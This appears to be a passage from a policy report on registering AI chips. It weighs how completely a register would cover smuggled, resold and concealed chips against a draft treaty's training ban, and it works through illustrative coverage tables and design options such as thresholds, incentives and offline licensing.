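Sales records are least informative about smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Out of 3 million chips worldwide, 100,000 would be about 3 percent and 1 million would be 33 percent, so the effect on coverage could be small or large. Both shares would be lower against the larger stock of late 2025, but 1 million chips would still be far too many to leave out of a strict training ban. At the rate in the draft treaty, even 100,000 chips in a single cluster could complete a prohibited run in an afternoon.

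Most of these chips were presumably first sold in the ordinary way, so the maker's records may show when they left the factory and who first bought them. The trail may then lead to a front company or to a reseller that no longer exists. Scher and colleagues propose that investigators watch repair shops as well as smuggling networks, because people with smuggled chips still need someone to repair them.

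## What the compliance record implies for AI chips

Aarne and Petrie expect a census of existing AI chips to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of companies own most of them. Their expectation is plausible if coverage means the share of the world's computing power on the register. High coverage is less reassuring if a government wants to prevent anyone from having enough unregistered chips for a banned training run, because a register could include 96 percent of the chips and still miss hundreds of thousands.

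### High coverage with many chips missing

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Other named companies own some of the rest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them.

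To see how concentrated ownership affects a register, suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and large firms own 90 percent of them.

| Holders | Number | H100-equivalents | Compliance | Registered | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 100 | 9,000,000 | 99% | 8,910,000 | 90,000 |
| Medium holders | 2,000 | 800,000 | 80% | 640,000 | 160,000 |
| Small holders | 5,000 | 200,000 | 20% | 40,000 | 160,000 |
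| Total | 7,100 | 10,000,000 | | 9,590,000 | 410,000 |

If the holders in each group are all the same size, only 2,700 of the 7,100 holders (38 percent) have registered, slightly below the lowest compliance estimate for hobby drones in 2016. Yet the register covers 95.9 percent of the computing power.

It also misses 410,000 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty would make countries register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and the missing chips are enough for more than 25,000 clusters of 16. At the computing rate the treaty's drafters use, the missing chips together could complete a banned training run in about 41 minutes.

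The missing chips belong to 4,401 different holders, so nobody could easily bring them together. What each holder could do alone matters more. A small holder with 40 H100-equivalents would need almost ten months for a banned run, and a medium holder with 400 would need 29 days. The one missing large firm, with 90,000, would need only three hours, so the most dangerous missing holder is in the group with the best compliance.

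*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also argues in favor of registers. Training across scattered sites is less efficient than training in one place, so an evader needs more chips in total, which makes it hard to evade a register this way if it tracks a large fraction of the stock. Thousands of small unregistered holdings are therefore less worrying, but the argument doesn't help with a large firm missing from the register, because that firm already has all its chips.

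Small holdings matter more if a government wants to control how people use finished models. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a ban on using AI for certain research could be verified with high confidence only by monitoring nearly every relevant cluster, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

The next table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

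| Change | Coverage | H100-equivalents missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 410,000 |
| Every small holder registers | 97.5% | 250,000 |
| No small holder registers | 95.5% | 450,000 |
| Large firms comply at 95% | 92.3% | 770,000 |
| Large firms own 78%, medium holders 16%, small holders 6% | 91.2% | 878,000 |
| One large firm with 1 million refuses | 86.0% | 1,400,000 |

Small holders hardly affect the number of missing chips, but a single large firm more than triples it by refusing to register. A firm of that size is plausible, since the five biggest owners averaged 14 percent of the actual stock each.

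The example's 99 percent for large firms is also higher than any rate in the compliance record. At most 55 percent of European data-center operators, the closest comparison to large chip owners, complied, though a chip register with penalties and a full list of owners could do much better. Concentrated ownership makes checking easy, because officials could send someone to each of a hundred firms, but it doesn't by itself make companies report.

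### Do the causes of compliance favor chips?

#### Makers' records

The best-supported explanation for compliance is that records identify the owner, and chip makers have good records of their biggest customers. Nvidia's top four or five customers made up about half of its data-center revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch used company disclosures and analysts' estimates, so officials who could demand the invoices should learn more. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

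It is possible to know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch had identified buildings housing just 15 percent of them, though it was looking only for large sites.

A chip maker's first customer may not be the final owner, as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) also reports how Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. American investigators think Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which it denies. Megaspeed would not let visiting Nvidia staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes. Someone has to inspect a server in person to find out whether the buyer still has it, because an invoice can show only that the buyer bought it.

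When ownership is shared, a law that just says "the owner" must register could leave each party assuming that another has done it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that investors or developers may own part of a data center that people associate with one technology company. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use.

#### Dependence on suppliers

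A rifle can work for decades without help from its maker, but the owner of an AI chip usually wants software updates, security fixes and repairs, and will probably want to buy newer chips.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses data from the servers and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That would be only about half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count.

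No gun register had comparable leverage over owners, so this could be the biggest advantage chips have, but it is almost untested. The FAA never tried the closest parallel, a software lock for drones. People with smuggled chips have presumably already learned to manage without official support.

#### Visible power use

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. The exact cutoff is uncertain because the sample included so few small sites.

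Smaller sites are harder to detect. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

Even some large sites are hard to identify from electricity records. A steady 10-megawatt load could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. Power use is therefore most helpful for checking the big owners that officials can already find through sales records.

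#### Fear of limits or seizure

Chip owners would have good reason to worry about what comes after registration. Aarne and Petrie recommend a fairly low registration threshold partly because the register would make it easier to extend oversight to those chips later if they proved more dangerous than expected. Under the draft treaty, owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored building.

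Companies that own AI chips can have far more money at stake than gun owners. At 2025 prices, 400 H100s were worth around $12.5 million, although older chips are worth less. A company with that much to lose might sue before it hides any chips, since its investors, auditors or employees could report it. But fear of confiscation explained little about which gun registers did well, and nobody has tested how it affects companies whose main assets were the things they had to register.

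#### Resale

Large firms will sell their old chips as they replace them, some of them to smaller buyers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects AI chips to spread more widely, at least in absolute numbers, unless governments intervene. That could leave enough untracked chips for a large training run even if officials still knew where most chips were.

A sale is also a chance to update the register. A 2024 report led by Cambridge researchers proposed that producers, sellers and resellers tell an international chip registry about every transfer, though the researchers warned of a black market in untraceable "ghost chips" (Flaherty, in *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*). Governments could go further and make each buyer register all the chips they already have, as New Zealand does with gun buyers and their guns. Neither rule would cover owners who never buy or sell chips again.

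#### Owners with smuggled chips

Owners of smuggled chips, like Russian miners who steal electricity, would be reporting an offense if they registered. Epoch's ownership estimates exclude smuggled chips.

An amnesty might persuade a company to register chips it unknowingly bought from a dishonest reseller. For everyone else, it would have to forgive smuggling, which would encourage more people to smuggle chips and wait for the next amnesty.

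#### States that hide chips from treaty partners

A state that signs an AI treaty might have reason to hide a stock of chips from other governments, and nothing in the compliance record resembles this problem. The governments that ran gun, drone and data-center registers sometimes ran them badly, but they had no reason to hide the registered items from other governments. Barnett suggests that states could stockpile chips before a ban takes effect, or refuse to let anyone count the chips at military sites. An honest state would also have trouble proving that it had hidden nothing.

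Scher and colleagues think that even a classified program will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, so they suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of sales records. Other options include inspecting suspicious sites and reviewing documents from suppliers of cooling and power equipment. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a data center that is underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find even with these methods.

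Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site near the upper end would be hard to hide. Ten thousand H100-equivalents are 0.1 percent of the stock in the example and could complete a banned run in a little over a day. Aarne and Petrie's claim about coverage is therefore much stronger for companies in a cooperative country than for the country itself.

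### Design choices

#### Building the list before asking owners

New Zealand's police already had a list of recorded guns, so they could contact the owners. A chip register could start with a similar list, compiled from makers' and resellers' invoices.

Linking the invoices would take skilled staff, and the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau is already short of resources. For that reason, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) favors checks by private companies alongside the bureau. Linking the invoices would also require chipmakers to reveal their customers and perhaps their prices.

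The main danger is that officials come to treat the list as a complete count of what exists. New Zealand's list missed at least a thousand guns. A list of chip sales would be least complete for the smuggled and resold chips that matter most, and it could miss them even if it matched every invoice.

#### Contacting holders directly

Writing to every known chip holder would be cheap, since the example has only 7,100 of them, compared with more than 200,000 gun license holders in New Zealand. Denmark's audit letters are the best evidence that contacting people improves compliance. Those letters threatened a real audit, however, so officials would need inspectors to back up a similar threat.

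If a letter lists the chips that officials know about, a dishonest owner learns which ones they don't. Officials could avoid this by asking for a full declaration and then comparing it with the invoices. They should also ask companies that have sold all their chips to reply, as New Zealand does with license holders who have no guns.

#### Setting the size threshold

If the law in the example covered only holders with at least 100 H100-equivalents, instead of 16, officials would have 2,100 holders to pursue instead of 7,100, and coverage would drop only from 95.9 percent to 95.5 percent. For a government that mainly wants to know where most of the computing power is, the lower threshold seems to add a lot of work for very little extra coverage.

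The case for a low threshold is stronger for a training ban. Somebody could combine many small clusters, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 1,000 chips today would take 100 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest.

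A low threshold costs little to administer if owners cooperate, as Aarne and Petrie argue. The compliance record suggests that many small owners would not, and a government that sets a threshold it can't enforce may teach owners that they can ignore the register. As a compromise, the government could start with a high threshold and publish a timetable for lowering it, but owners could use the delay to sell or split up their clusters.

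#### Offering something for registering

Unlike Canadian gun shops with banned stock, chip owners can still use their chips or rent them out, so a modest payment would tempt them less. Buying all 200,000 H100-equivalents from the small holders in the example would cost about $6.3 billion at 2025 prices and would add at most 1.6 percentage points to coverage.

Access to new chips would cost the government less and might be worth more to the owner, as Belfield's proposal implies. It would work best on companies that are still growing. A university with a single old cluster, or a firm leaving the business, would have little reason to want it. Any reward also goes mostly to large firms that would have registered anyway, and the government would have to decide whether people with smuggled chips could claim it.

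#### Limiting later use of the data

A law could bar officials from using the register for taxes or unrelated investigations, and punish leaks. Scher and colleagues point to a rule that forbids International Atomic Energy Agency staff from disclosing industrial secrets they learn at work. Such limits might reassure companies that don't want competitors to know what chips they have. They would also protect owners from thieves and spies, who could use a list of chip locations.

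Promising owners confidentiality would make the register less useful. Investigators might be unable to use it against smugglers, and outsiders couldn't check it for missing companies, as has happened with Europe's data-center reports. Owners may not believe the promise anyway, because a later government can change the law.

#### Settling legal authority first

The rule on braced pistols shows why a government should have clear authority before it sets a deadline. A new president can easily undo a register based on an executive order, as happened with the 2023 order on large computing clusters. A chip law should also make clear whether it covers chips sold or exported before it passed. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act leaves this unclear.

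Passing a clear law takes time, during which chips can move, and a long public debate would warn anyone who wanted to build up an unregistered stock. Governments could reduce this risk by immediately ordering chipmakers to preserve their sales records, which would require nothing of owners and wouldn't depend on the final registration threshold. New legislation also can't guarantee that courts will uphold the register.

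#### Making support or operation depend on registration

Chipmakers could refuse updates and repairs to anyone who had not registered. In a stricter version, called offline licensing, a chip would stop working when its license expired unless the authorities renewed the license. An owner who ignored a letter about registering could then lose the use of the chip.

Withholding security fixes would leave unregistered owners open to hackers, and those owners would include universities and small firms that had simply missed the deadline. Licensing could cause worse damage, because a failure in the renewal system could shut down chips that hospitals or banks were relying on.

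Either version would be hardest to apply to existing chips, because their owners could decline the update that adds the restriction. Foreign buyers would also object to another government being able to turn off their equipment. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some enforcement mechanisms would let whoever controls them restrict particular users' chips more or less arbitrarily. Customers worried about this could buy from a maker in another country, and their next chips might not appear on the register.
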